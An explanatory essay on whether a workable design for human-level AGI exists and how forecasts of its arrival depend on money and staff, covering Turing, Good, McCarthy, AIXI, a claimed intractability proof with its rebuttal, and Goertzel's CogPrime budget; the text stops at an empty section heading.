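# How close are researchers to human-level AGI? Whether a workable design exists, and how soon money and staff could build it

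## What "how close are we?" asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can do. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher who has studied AI predictions, defines it as a machine "capable of human-comparable cognitive performance". John McCarthy (2007), the computer scientist widely credited with coining the term "artificial intelligence", described the goal as programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans do. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy complained that slow progress had led many people to redefine AI so that humans kept part of the task. A system that meets this narrower definition could be finished and on sale while human-level AGI was still far off.

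People who ask how close researchers are to human-level AGI usually want to know two things. One is its theoretical feasibility: can anyone build such a system at all, and does anyone have a design that would work? The other is the pragmatic timeline: when will it arrive, given the money, people and compute that go into it? (Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, counted in operations.)

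A person can be very sure that human-level AI is feasible without being able to say when it will arrive. McCarthy (1973) took this position in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, a memo about policy at ARPA, the Pentagon agency that paid for much of American AI research. He had no doubt that machines would eventually manage any intellectual task humans can do, because he held that intelligence is a mechanism and a computer can implement any mechanism. But he thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to define a development programme with a substantial chance of producing it in a specific time. He considered the problem about as hard as designing an artificial animal in DNA that would have specified properties and breed true.

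McCarthy found that a workable design was missing, meaning a plan specific enough to build from that would yield human-level AGI with affordable compute and no further basic discovery. An algorithm that would succeed only with more computation than anyone could pay for doesn't qualify, and neither does a diagram with a box marked "learning" whose contents someone still has to invent. McCarthy also thought, in the same memo, that human-level computer vision was outside "development range", meaning engineers could not yet schedule the work, while vision good enough for factories was probably inside it.

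The word "close" is also ambiguous, even once a design exists. It can mean that little work remains or that the work is going fast. Work is usually measured in person-years, where one person-year is the work one person does in a year. If a project has 3,000 person-years left and the work divides evenly, sixty staff would finish it in fifty years and 3,000 staff would finish it in one. Work rarely divides evenly, and the formulas that convert effort into dates differ mostly in how they handle this. Because the date depends on staff and money, forecasters often make conditional forecasts, such as "within five years if funded". If the funding never comes, five years without AGI are not evidence against the forecast.

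### Turing's sixty workers

Alan Turing made an early forecast in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replaced the question "can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years programmers could make computers play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. This test is much easier than human-level AGI, because a machine could pass it and still be useless at most jobs.

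Turing first argued that hardware was not the obstacle. Computer components in 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10 billion to a million billion binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end and suspected that most of this capacity was used to retain visual impressions. He would have been surprised if the imitation game needed more than a billion digits. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at two billion. The remaining task was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that "about sixty workers, working steadily through the fifty years might accomplish the job".

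He did not write out the multiplication, but it goes like this:

60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits = 1,095,000,000 digits

This is 3,000 person-years of work, which would produce just over the billion digits of storage. With weekends and holidays off, the total drops to perhaps 750 million, which is close enough for such a rough guess. Turing counted storage in binary digits but did not specify whether the digits he wrote were binary or decimal. If they were decimal, his sixty workers would produce roughly three times what was needed.

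The inputs to Turing's calculation matter more than its units. He took fifty years from his own forecast and calculated how many workers could meet it. He also assumed the size of the program, and the answer is extremely sensitive to that assumption. At Turing's rate, sixty people would fill ten million digits of storage, a capacity he thought practicable with the techniques of 1950, in under six months. They would need more than 450 years to fill ten billion, the bottom of the range for the brain.

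His estimate depends mostly on the condition that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Workers who never throw anything away already know what to write, so they have a workable design. If they discarded nine digits out of ten, a manager could plan for 600 people instead of sixty, but without a design nobody knows what fraction they would discard.

Turing thought that "some more expeditious method" was desirable, and he proposed programming a child's mind and then teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. An adult mind, he observed, comes from an initial state at birth, an education, and other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He did not expect the first child machine to be any good,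 so the experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this with evolution but hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

This change of design voids the staffing estimate. Most of the billion digits would now get into the machine through teaching instead of typing, and the cost would depend on how many child machines failed before one succeeded. Turing had no figure for that. He had built one simple child machine and taught it a few things, by a method he called too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. And each failed child machine goes into the wastepaper basket, so the better method starts by giving up the one condition on which the estimate rested. (The leading AI systems of 2026 also get most of their abilities from training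 and not from hand-written rules, so they descend from the child machine and not from the sixty workers.)

### Good's price and McCarthy's Einsteins

Twelve years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the mathematician I. J. Good estimated the money needed instead of the staff. He guessed that machines able to take over the hardest problems of science would come in 1978 and would cost about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. "It would be cheap at the price," he added. Good gave the cost as 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, as transcribed by Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

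Good based the price on the number of parts in the brain. He put the human cerebral cortex at about ten billion neurons with perhaps a hundred dendrites each, so his central estimate works out at five cents a neuron. He suspected that this was too high, since future electronic components would run about a million times as fast as a neuron. He thought the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a baby would then cost many times as much, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than an ordinary baby. Good took the same view of costs in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. A speaker on British television had said that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a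 machine would be uneconomical, but thought that one costing twice as much could probably far surpass any human.

This makes progress beyond a lizard-level machine a matter of budget, but Good had no design for the lizard-level machine itself. In the 1962 essay, he doubted that programming techniques alone would be enough and thought builders might need networks with some randomness in them, closer to the structure of a brain. His error bars therefore describe uncertainty about the cost of a machine whose basic design was still undecided. They leave out the chance that the design would not work. Good took that possibility seriously and allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

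Good's forecasts also changed over time. Muehlhauser quotes a report from 1959 in which Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 13 and 30 years, if it was going to happen in the next hundred years at all. He thought it more likely than not that it would. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, plus or minus ten years, so his central estimate had moved from about 1979 to about 1994 in eleven years.

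McCarthy's best-known remark on the subject separates insight from money. Muehlhauser found it in a 1977 article, though writers often date it to 1978. McCarthy said there that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs: "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". He added that "you want the Einsteins first", and that he believed it would take five to 500 years. The exact figures are unreliable because they vary between tellings. Markoff (2011), in McCarthy's *New York Times* obituary, gives 1.8 Einsteins and one-tenth of the Manhattan Project's resources, while BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* adds two Maxwells and five Faradays.

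McCarthy was serious that the Einsteins had to come before the Manhattan Project. That project, the American crash programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost nearly $2 billion and employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. Three-tenths of the cost is about $600 million, which is surprisingly close to Good's central figure, though the dollars come from different decades. So the two men roughly agreed on the cost but disagreed about whether money was the main obstacle. McCarthy thought no amount of money and staff could replace the Einsteins, and he had some experience to draw on. The Stanford laboratory he founded in the early 1960s had Pentagon funding and, according to Markoff, the goal of creating a working artificial intelligence within a decade. McCarthy wrote his memo about the impossibility of defining such a programme in 1973, when that decade was almost over.

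McCarthy kept to the range of five to 500 years for the rest of his career. In *AI: The Second Wave*, McCarthy (1987) said that some of the conceptual problems were "not even formulated", and noted that getting from Mendel to the genetic code took a hundred years. In a lecture, McCarthy (2004) gave the range as "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." An ordinary project estimate should shrink as the work gets done, but this one was the same after 27 years because it was never a measure of the work left. The rest might go quickly if only one idea is missing and someone has it next spring, but 500 years is not absurd if ten are missing and each can be seen only after the one before it is found.

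In the same lecture McCarthy said that more of the same would not be enough, whether that meant computers a thousand times faster, more entries in Cyc (a hand-built database of common-sense facts), or bigger neural nets. Three years later he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". His view of bigger neural nets is now the most open to question, because the strongest AI systems of 2026 are enormous neural networks. People still disagree about how much of these systems' ability comes from size and how much from new ideas.

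A range that wide is not much use for planning. Even without a design, forecasters can do better by putting probabilities on dates. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that Sandberg and Bostrom tried this at a conference in 2011. They asked participants by what year they would give human-level machine intelligence a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Thirty-five people replied, and the median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2050. McCarthy's objection still applies, and putting the answers as percentages does not make them better informed, because the condition excludes only catastrophes and each respondent still had to guess how long the unknown ideas would take to discover.

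### What a date means in each case

If a workable design exists and there are ample resources to build it, a predicted date for AGI is a schedule. It can still slip for familiar reasons, such as late parts or bad management, but a manager can count the remaining tasks. Turing's sixty workers would have been in this position if someone had hired them and they had known what program to write.

When researchers have a design but lack resources, any date they forecast is conditional, mostly on finding a patron. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage planned a general-purpose mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine. Turing credited him with "all the essential ideas", so in one sense Babbage was very close to a computer, yet he never completed the machine. Turing explained that it was not a very attractive prospect at the time, since it would have been faster than a human with pencil and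 paper but about a hundred times slower than the Manchester computer of 1950, itself one of the slower modern machines. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who attached a budget to his own AGI design, has claimed to be in much the same position as Babbage. Such a claim is hard to test without the money, because the forecaster can always blame a lack of funding.

A field with ample resources but no design is easier to misjudge, because hiring and spending look like progress. Any predicted date is then a guess about when someone will discover a workable design. Money can improve the odds by paying for more people to try more things, but it is uncertain by how much, and some of the money will go to developing approaches that turn out not to work. McCarthy's Stanford laboratory spent its first decade with ample resources but no design.

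If researchers lack both a workable design and the money and staff to build it, a forecast has to include the time needed to find the design and then to get it funded. Mendel's contemporaries could not have predicted when anyone would read the genetic code, and a confident prediction from one of them would have reflected his temperament far more than any knowledge of genetics.

Researchers also disagree about which of these cases they are in. In 2007 McCarthy reported that a few people thought human-level AI could be reached just by writing many more programs of the existing kind and assembling vast databases of facts, so the date depended on how much work was done. He believed that most AI researchers thought fundamental new ideas were necessary, and he concluded that nobody could predict the date.

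## Is human-level AGI possible in principle?

McCarthy could be sure that human-level AI was possible and still refuse to predict when it would arrive, because "possible" has weaker and stronger senses. The weakest claim is that no law of physics or theorem rules out AGI. A stronger claim is that researchers know a procedure that would produce AGI on a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The strongest is that they know a procedure that would produce it with compute somebody can afford.

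These three grades of feasibility need different evidence. One existing example of general intelligence and a reason to think a machine could match it are enough to show that nothing forbids AGI. Showing that a procedure would work with unlimited compute requires an exact statement of the problem and a proof that the procedure solves it, though nobody has to run it. Showing that AGI is possible with affordable compute requires a cost estimate, and the best evidence is a system that already does part of the job at a known cost. This third grade comes closest to a workable design, and Goertzel claims it for CogPrime, his AGI design.

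For predicting when AGI will arrive, it only matters much whether AGI can be built with the resources people can obtain, not whether it could be built with unlimited ones. Chess is finite, so a computer with unlimited time could search every line of play to the end and play perfectly. No machine could complete that search, so knowing this didn't help predict when a computer would beat the world champion, which happened in 1997. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, brute-force search fails in practice even in chess, and progress came from ways of searching less.

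### The argument from the brain

The usual case that nothing forbids AGI starts from the one example everybody accepts. McCarthy's point about mechanisms was a short version of it. With its premises written out, the argument runs:

1. The human brain does human-level intellectual work, and the brain is a physical system.
2. A computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical system as closely as necessary.
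3. A computer that simulated a brain closely enough would do the same intellectual work.

It follows that a machine could do human-level intellectual work.

People who believe in an immaterial mind will reject the claim that the brain does the reasoning. They can accept that injuries, drugs and anaesthetics change how people reason, because a mind that used the brain as an instrument would reason badly with an impaired one. But an immaterial mind would have to make neurons fire to affect what anyone says or writes, and nobody has found neurons firing without a physical cause. A milder objection is that a machine might do all the work a person can and still have no experiences. That may be true, but the definition of human-level AGI concerns only the work.

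The claim that a computer can simulate any physical system is a conjecture. Genewein and colleagues call it widely accepted but not undisputed, and name the physicist Roger Penrose as a dissenter. Penrose suspects that consciousness depends on undiscovered physics that no computer could simulate, perhaps connected with the collapse of the quantum wave function. His main evidence comes from Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that for any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, there is a true statement that the system cannot prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, and later Penrose, argued that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, so the mathematician's mind cannot be equivalent to the system. People still use the argument. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025), an essay against the view that the mind is a computer, cites both men.

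But the mathematician can see that Gödel's statement is true only by knowing that the system is consistent. Nobody could check this for a program as complicated as the one a brain might be running, and people contradict themselves often enough to make its consistency doubtful. Turing gave a similar reply in 1950, arguing that although the theorem limits every particular machine, nobody has proved that human minds escape such limits. AI systems have also begun to prove major theorems, including one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, so much advanced mathematics evidently doesn't need Penrose's physics.

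Even if Penrose is right, that wouldn't rule out human-level AGI. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows human thought to be some kind of computation, though not one that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could carry out. Engineers might then build a machine that uses the same physics as the brain, though it wouldn't be an ordinary computer.

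Simulating intellectual work seems to produce real work, because the product is information. A simulated calculator gives real sums, and a simulated engineer's bridge design would be as usable as anyone else's. Critics point out that a simulated storm makes nobody wet, but that example involves a physical effect rather than information.

A different worry is that the brain may be too complicated to understand. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* that under certain conditions nobody could ever explain the mind in terms of the brain, even if the mind is entirely physical. That would be a problem for a project that planned to work out the brain's principles and reimplement them. It is less of a problem for the argument that human-level AGI is possible in principle, since a simulation can copy the parts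 without anyone understanding the whole, just as evolution produced brains without anyone understanding them.

The argument from the brain is good evidence that AGI is possible in principle. The main remaining doubt is whether ordinary computers could achieve it, since the brain might rely on physics that they can't compute. The argument includes no method for building AGI or estimate of the cost, and it was about as convincing in 1950 as it is now.

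### AIXI: a procedure for unlimited compute

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the best-known attempt at an AI procedure that assumes unlimited compute. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) starts by observing that unlimited compute makes perfect chess easy, because the rules define the problem completely, but driving a car or surviving in nature stays hard because nobody has written down exactly what the problem is. He offered AIXI as both a mathematical definition of the AI problem and its ideal solution.

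AIXI is an agent that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle it outputs an action and receives an observation and a number called the reward. Its goal is to collect as much total reward as possible over its lifetime of *m* cycles. If the agent knew exactly how the environment worked, it could compare all possible behaviours and choose the best. Hutter calls this assumption unrealistic and remarks that it makes everything trivial. AIXI lacks that knowledge, so it considers every environment a computer program could generate.

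It gives shorter programs more weight. For any sequence of actions a₁…aₘ and inputs x₁…xₘ, the weight is

ξ(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The sum covers every program q that would produce exactly those inputs in response to those actions, and ℓ(q) is q's length in binary digits. Each extra digit halves a program's weight. The Greek letter ξ (xi) gives AIXI the second half of its name.

In cycle *k* the agent then chooses the action

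aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ)

where rₖ is the reward in cycle *k*. Each Σ adds up all the inputs that could come next, and each "max" picks the best action at that point, on the assumption that the agent will keep choosing well later. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the highest total. In words: consider every possible future, multiply the reward in it by the weight of the programs that would produce it, and take the action with the best weighted sum. Programs that conflict with what has already happened contribute nothing, and this is how the agent learns.

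AIXI favours simple explanations but will act on a more complicated one if enough reward depends on it. Suppose only two programs still fit its experience, one 20 binary digits long and the other 30. AIXI gives the shorter one 1,024 times the weight. Action A earns a reward of 1 under the short program and nothing under the long one, while action B earns nothing under the short program and 500 under the long one. AIXI chooses A, because A's weighted reward is 1,024 and B's is 500. If B earned 2,000 under the long program, AIXI would choose B.

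Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. As Genewein and colleagues explain, this is true in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. A specialised agent can beat AIXI in a particular environment. The average also depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Changing the language alters program lengths by at most a fixed amount, which theorists often ignore but which could matter in practice.

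No computer, however large, can run AIXI. Calculating ξ requires identifying which programs would produce a given sequence of inputs, and some programs run for ever without producing the next one. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs. A computer could run all the programs side by side and add each one's weight when matching output appears. Its estimate of ξ would rise towards the true value, but there would be no way to tell how large the remaining gap was. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that this approximation from below works for ξ but not for the AIXI agent itself. Choosing an action means comparing totals, and a program that finishes late can reverse the comparison. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a weaker positive result, that some procedures eventually settle on nearly optimal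 behaviour, though an observer could not tell when one had settled.

AIXI also has no hypothesis that describes a world containing AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and is not computable itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* is one attempt to extend the theory to agents that are part of their own environment.

Strictly speaking, then, AIXI needs more than unlimited compute, but Hutter's bounded version, AIXI-tl, needs only a finite amount. It considers programs up to *l* bits long that take at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn, and AIXI-tl keeps only the programs it can prove never overestimate. In every cycle, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter (2000) reports in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic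 Probability* that AIXI-tl is superior to any other agent within the same limits of time and size.

If the argument from the brain is right, some program can do human-level intellectual work, and AIXI-tl should match it once *l* and *t* are large enough. This guarantee covers only programs whose estimates the proof system can certify, so AIXI-tl would reject even a brilliant program if its estimate were unprovable. Somebody also has to supply rewards that measure the full range of intellectual work. Subject to those two conditions, AIXI-tl is a fair example of a known procedure for AGI with unlimited compute.

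Each cycle takes about t × 2^l steps, because there are about 2^l programs to run. A program of 100 binary digits is about as long as a dozen typed characters. To make one decision, a computer that performs a billion billion operations a second would need about 40,000 years just to give every program of that length a single operation. Turing guessed a billion binary digits for the imitation game, and the number of programs of that length is about 300 million decimal digits long. Hutter would have liked an agent that matched all its rivals without using more time than they do, but he warned in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the first AIXI paper, that such an agent may not exist.

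Faster computers would do little to make AIXI-tl practical. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Each fourfold increase would let AIXI-tl consider programs two digits longer, so on that trend it would reach Turing's billion digits in roughly 500 million years. This isn't a forecast, because nobody expects to build AGI by running every possible program. A practical method would have to find good programs while ignoring nearly all the others, and AIXI doesn't specify how to do that. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which people can understand without immediately knowing how to build a modern engine. They think AIXI lends some theoretical support to training large models on huge amounts of data, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

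### A claimed proof that AGI is unaffordable

A proof that no practical procedure could produce human-level AGI might also settle the question. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved this for AI systems that learn from data. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so they don't dispute the conclusion of the argument from the brain. But they claim that making such a system is intractable, meaning that the time or data required grows so fast with the complexity of the situations it must handle that realistic ones are infeasible.

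They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of up to *n* binary digits, with something a person might do in it. For each situation, Bₛ is the set of human-like behaviours and B is the set of all possible behaviours. Her task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than K digits whose algorithm A satisfies

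Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. On the right, |Bₛ|/|B| is the score from guessing and ε(n) is a small margin. If two behaviours out of ten are human-like, Ingenia's program has to be right slightly more than 20 per cent of the time. Her method only has to succeed with some probability δ(n). Both δ and ε may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*.

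The other assumptions are generous too. Ingenia's data contain no errors, she may use any existing or future learning method, and a suitable algorithm is guaranteed to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even for her, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

Their "Ingenia Theorem" is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives sample binary strings, each labeled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does meaningfully better than a coin toss. The solver is guaranteed that one of these is true and must say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

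Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could feed it the samples from the puzzle, treating strings as situations and labels as behaviours. She would test the resulting program on fresh samples, repeat the process many times and keep the best program. If that program clearly beat chance, she would answer "perfect", and otherwise "chance". She would nearly always be right, so she would have a fast solution to the puzzle, but no fast solution exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method for human behaviour can exist and that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy".

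The proof fails when Ingenia gives the puzzle to her learning method, according to Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), which later appeared in the same journal as the original paper. Her method only had to learn human behaviour, and the strings in the puzzle are not human behaviour. The proof works if the method must learn from every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, and the original paper's appendix does require success "regardless of the distribution". But then the theorem is about learning anything, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are not learnable. A method that can't learn from every distribution may still be able to learn human behaviour.

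Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things people have already done. If we replace human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the mathematics stays the same, so learning to classify those photographs should be intractable. But neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same reasoning would imply that no machine can learn the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

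Defenders could answer that human behaviour is so varied that it is nearly arbitrary. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that human thought is open-ended, and that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can. Some human behaviour would then be the output of functions that are very hard to learn, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography. Guerzhoy replies that the data might include the person's written working, which would make learning easier. If someone deliberately leaves the working out, the task may become impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, neither a machine nor a human onlooker can predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, so failing at this wouldn't make a machine less than human. And people may mostly carry out algorithms that somebody has already written down, which a learner could find in its data.

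To repair the proof, someone would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. They would also have to account for learning methods whose built-in assumptions suit the data, as those of some neural networks suit photographs. Nobody has done this, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable with reasonable resources. The theorem about arbitrary distributions still holds, but it doesn't support the conclusion about AGI, and how hard human behaviour is to learn remains an open question. Language models provide some evidence on that question, because the theorem requires little of a learner and they already predict what people write far better than chance.

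Even a repaired proof would have two further gaps. It would show how the required computation grows as situations get more complex, but would not establish how much is needed at any particular level of complexity. It would also depend on unproved conjectures, chiefly that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations, by AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, of a stronger conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A refutation would not make these problems easy, but it would mean that the time needed to solve some of them grows more slowly than most experts had assumed.

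In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues from the existence of human beings, who were produced by a physical process on Earth. If producing human-level language by any physical process is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or human beings are an exponentially unlikely accident. He finds it easier to doubt the conjecture than to believe in the accident. The accident is harder to dismiss than it looks, because only planets where it happened would have anyone to observe it. The argument also doesn't bear directly on Ingenia's task, because evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour. And it gives little evidence that people could afford to build AGI, since the process that produced humans took a whole planet more than three billion years.

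## The claim that a design exists and only money is missing

In October 2010 Ben Goertzel claimed to have an AGI design that, unlike Hutter's procedures, would run on the computers of the day. He had just finished a 900-page book about it, written with colleagues, and believed it contained a recipe for a human-level thinking machine. He lacked the roughly $25 million needed to build it, so if he was right, the obstacle to AGI was money rather than missing scientific ideas. That sum is a twentieth of Good's central estimate from 1962, even before allowing for 48 years of inflation.

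### CogPrime and its budget

CogPrime is the design, and OpenCog is the open-source software in which Goertzel's team was building it. CogPrime combines several older AI methods. It stores its knowledge in one large network of nodes and links. Some nodes stand for things people would recognise, such as a block or a dog, while others form as the system learns and may not match any human word. Several algorithms read and change this network. One draws inferences from uncertain facts, another evolves small programs by mutating and recombining them and keeping those that work best, and a third selects which parts of the network to focus on.

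Goertzel hoped this mixture would produce what he calls "cognitive synergy". Each algorithm alone soon has more possibilities than it can search, and in CogPrime the others are supposed to help. For example, a reasoner that can't identify which of a million facts are relevant to a question might use the attention module to shortlist a few hundred. The magazine The New Atlantis (2009), covering Goertzel's talk at the Singularity Summit conference, reported that he wanted to put many kinds of memory into the same knowledge base and let the nodes and links grow.

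The first goal was an "AGI toddler", a robot or a character in a virtual world that could learn roughly as a small child does. The book's last chapter describes how CogPrime would respond if someone asked it to build something surprising out of blocks. Goertzel planned to build the toddler, then teach and study it, much as Turing had proposed for his child machine.

He listed the smallest team that he thought could make reasonably fast progress:

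| Role | People |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 10 |
| Programmers for the underlying infrastructure | 5 |
| Robotics team | 5 |
| Virtual-world programmers | 5 |
| System administrator, two testers, project manager, documentation manager | 5 |
| Goertzel, his long-time partner Cassio Pennachin, and a business manager | 3 |
| **Total** | **33** |

At $130,000 a person, including overheads, the staff would cost about $4.3 million a year. Hardware and an office would bring this to $5 million, so five years would cost $25 million. Goertzel thought the same project might cost $10 million to $13 million outside the United States, or $35 million in Silicon Valley. He also thought the toddler might take as few as three years or as many as eight, which would cost $15 million to $40 million at $5 million a year.

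The plan would take 165 person-years, compared with 3,000 for Turing's sixty workers. But it covers only a toddler-level AI, which is far from human-level AGI. Goertzel suspected that going from there to the level of a prize-winning scientist might not take much longer, an optimism similar to Good's about the baby Newton. He did not estimate the staff or budget for that step.

He estimated that his teams had already implemented perhaps 40 per cent of CogPrime, depending on how one measured it, but warned that 40 per cent of a brain doesn't provide 40 per cent of a brain's function. One reason was that his company, Novamente, had mostly built the parts that were useful in its paid projects, not those that would have made the best platform for AGI. The idea of synergy suggests another reason. If the system's ability comes mainly from its parts helping each other, it depends on the number of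 working combinations. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, but four can form only six, so a system with 40 per cent of the parts has 13 per cent of the pairs.

The estimate had also been 40 per cent nearly four years earlier. In a talk published in early 2007, Goertzel (2007) described the Novamente system, a close relative of CogPrime, as "maybe 40 percent complete". The project had been a spare-time effort since 2001 and had only just gained three full-time staff. The estimate could have stayed the same despite progress between 2007 and 2010, because the two designs differ somewhat and the list of things to build may have grown as fast as the code. In that case, the percentage is a poor guide to how much work is left.

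### Testing the argument

Goertzel's case for funding CogPrime depends on four premises:

1. Each part will work roughly as expected.
2. If the parts work, the whole system will reach human-level AGI.
3. The remaining research problems are each about the size of a PhD thesis.
4. Goertzel can hire the right team, and it can do the work in about five years.

The first premise has the most evidence. Researchers had used logical reasoning systems since the 1960s and evolutionary ones since the 1970s, and Novamente had sold components of its system to customers such as the National Institutes of Health and US Army intelligence. But Goertzel himself said that these customers needed fairly simple pattern-finding and language analysis, and that the work didn't "get to the essence" of general intelligence. A reasoning program that can find patterns in biological data might still fail on the huge,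 constantly changing network that CogPrime would give it.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. In his essay *Dreams of AI Design* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticized any design that consists of boxes with meaningful labels and arrows between them, though he didn't mention CogPrime. "AI designs made of human parts are only dreams," he wrote. He argued that the designer of a box labeled "contemplation" predicts what it will do by imagining being contemplative, and so uses his own brain as the missing component, which a computer doesn't have.

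Yudkowsky contrasted these designs with ideas that replace a mental word with a calculation. People can't build a chess program that makes prudent moves, however long they discuss it, until they think of the minimax search tree. The program lists its possible moves and the opponent's replies, assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, and picks the move whose worst outcome is best. Its programmers can write this procedure without knowing what prudence feels like. He advised refusing venture capital to anyone who says that their AI will do something just like humans, and asking them to explain, without mentioning humans, what it does and why it should work.

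A reader quoted in *Seq Rerun Dreams of AI Design*, a later discussion of the essay, thought it would be more productive for investors just to demand specifics. A comparison with humans can be specific. For example, if the goal is a chat program that passes for human as often as the average person does, everyone can tell whether the program has succeeded.

CogPrime does better on these tests than a diagram of labelled boxes. Its algorithms were real programs with a mathematical basis, and building something surprising out of blocks is a fairly definite task. But "synergy" was still a label, because Goertzel expected the parts to help one another with otherwise impossible searches but had not calculated how much they would help or whether it would be enough. He acknowledged having no mathematical proof that the design would work. In 2024 he told the podcast host John Koetsier, in *AGI in 3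 to 8 years*, that the field still had no fully fleshed-out theory of general intelligence to compare with aerodynamics. He added that even aircraft designers, who have a theory, use wind tunnels to see whether a machine will fly. That is a fair reply to Yudkowsky, since people can build things they don't fully understand. But it means that only an experiment could have supported the second premise, and Goertzel was asking for the money to run that experiment.

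The third premise relies on Goertzel's ability to tell a thesis-sized problem from an impossible one. He had a lot of experience and thought his intuition about this was decent. But plenty of theses fail, and CogPrime needed several to succeed. He didn't say how many, but if there were ten, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten would succeed would be about 35 per cent. McCarthy would have rejected the premise altogether, because he thought some of the problems still had no formulation for a student to work on.

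Goertzel already had people in mind for the team. He wanted about half of them to have worked on OpenCog or Novamente, because newcomers would lose too much time getting up to speed. A sceptical programmer argued online that no team could build AGI with current software methods, and compared the attempt to building an aeroplane with Neolithic tools. Another participant replied that people understand aeroplanes and stone tools, but nobody understands AGI well enough to say which tools are inadequate.

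Goertzel had also run a bigger team before, at his company Webmind. Between 1998 and 2001, 45 people there did AGI research on an early version of the design, which he had been refining since about 1996. If the team stayed that size for three years, it put in 135 person-years, not far short of the 165 he asked for in 2010. Webmind produced prototypes and some valuable lessons, including what not to do, but no AI with a toddler's abilities. Goertzel could reasonably answer that the design had since improved and that computers had become much faster. Still, Webmind was the closest he had come to having the team he wanted, and its results are some evidence that the design of the late 1990s needed more than money.

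### Scoring a forecast when the money never comes

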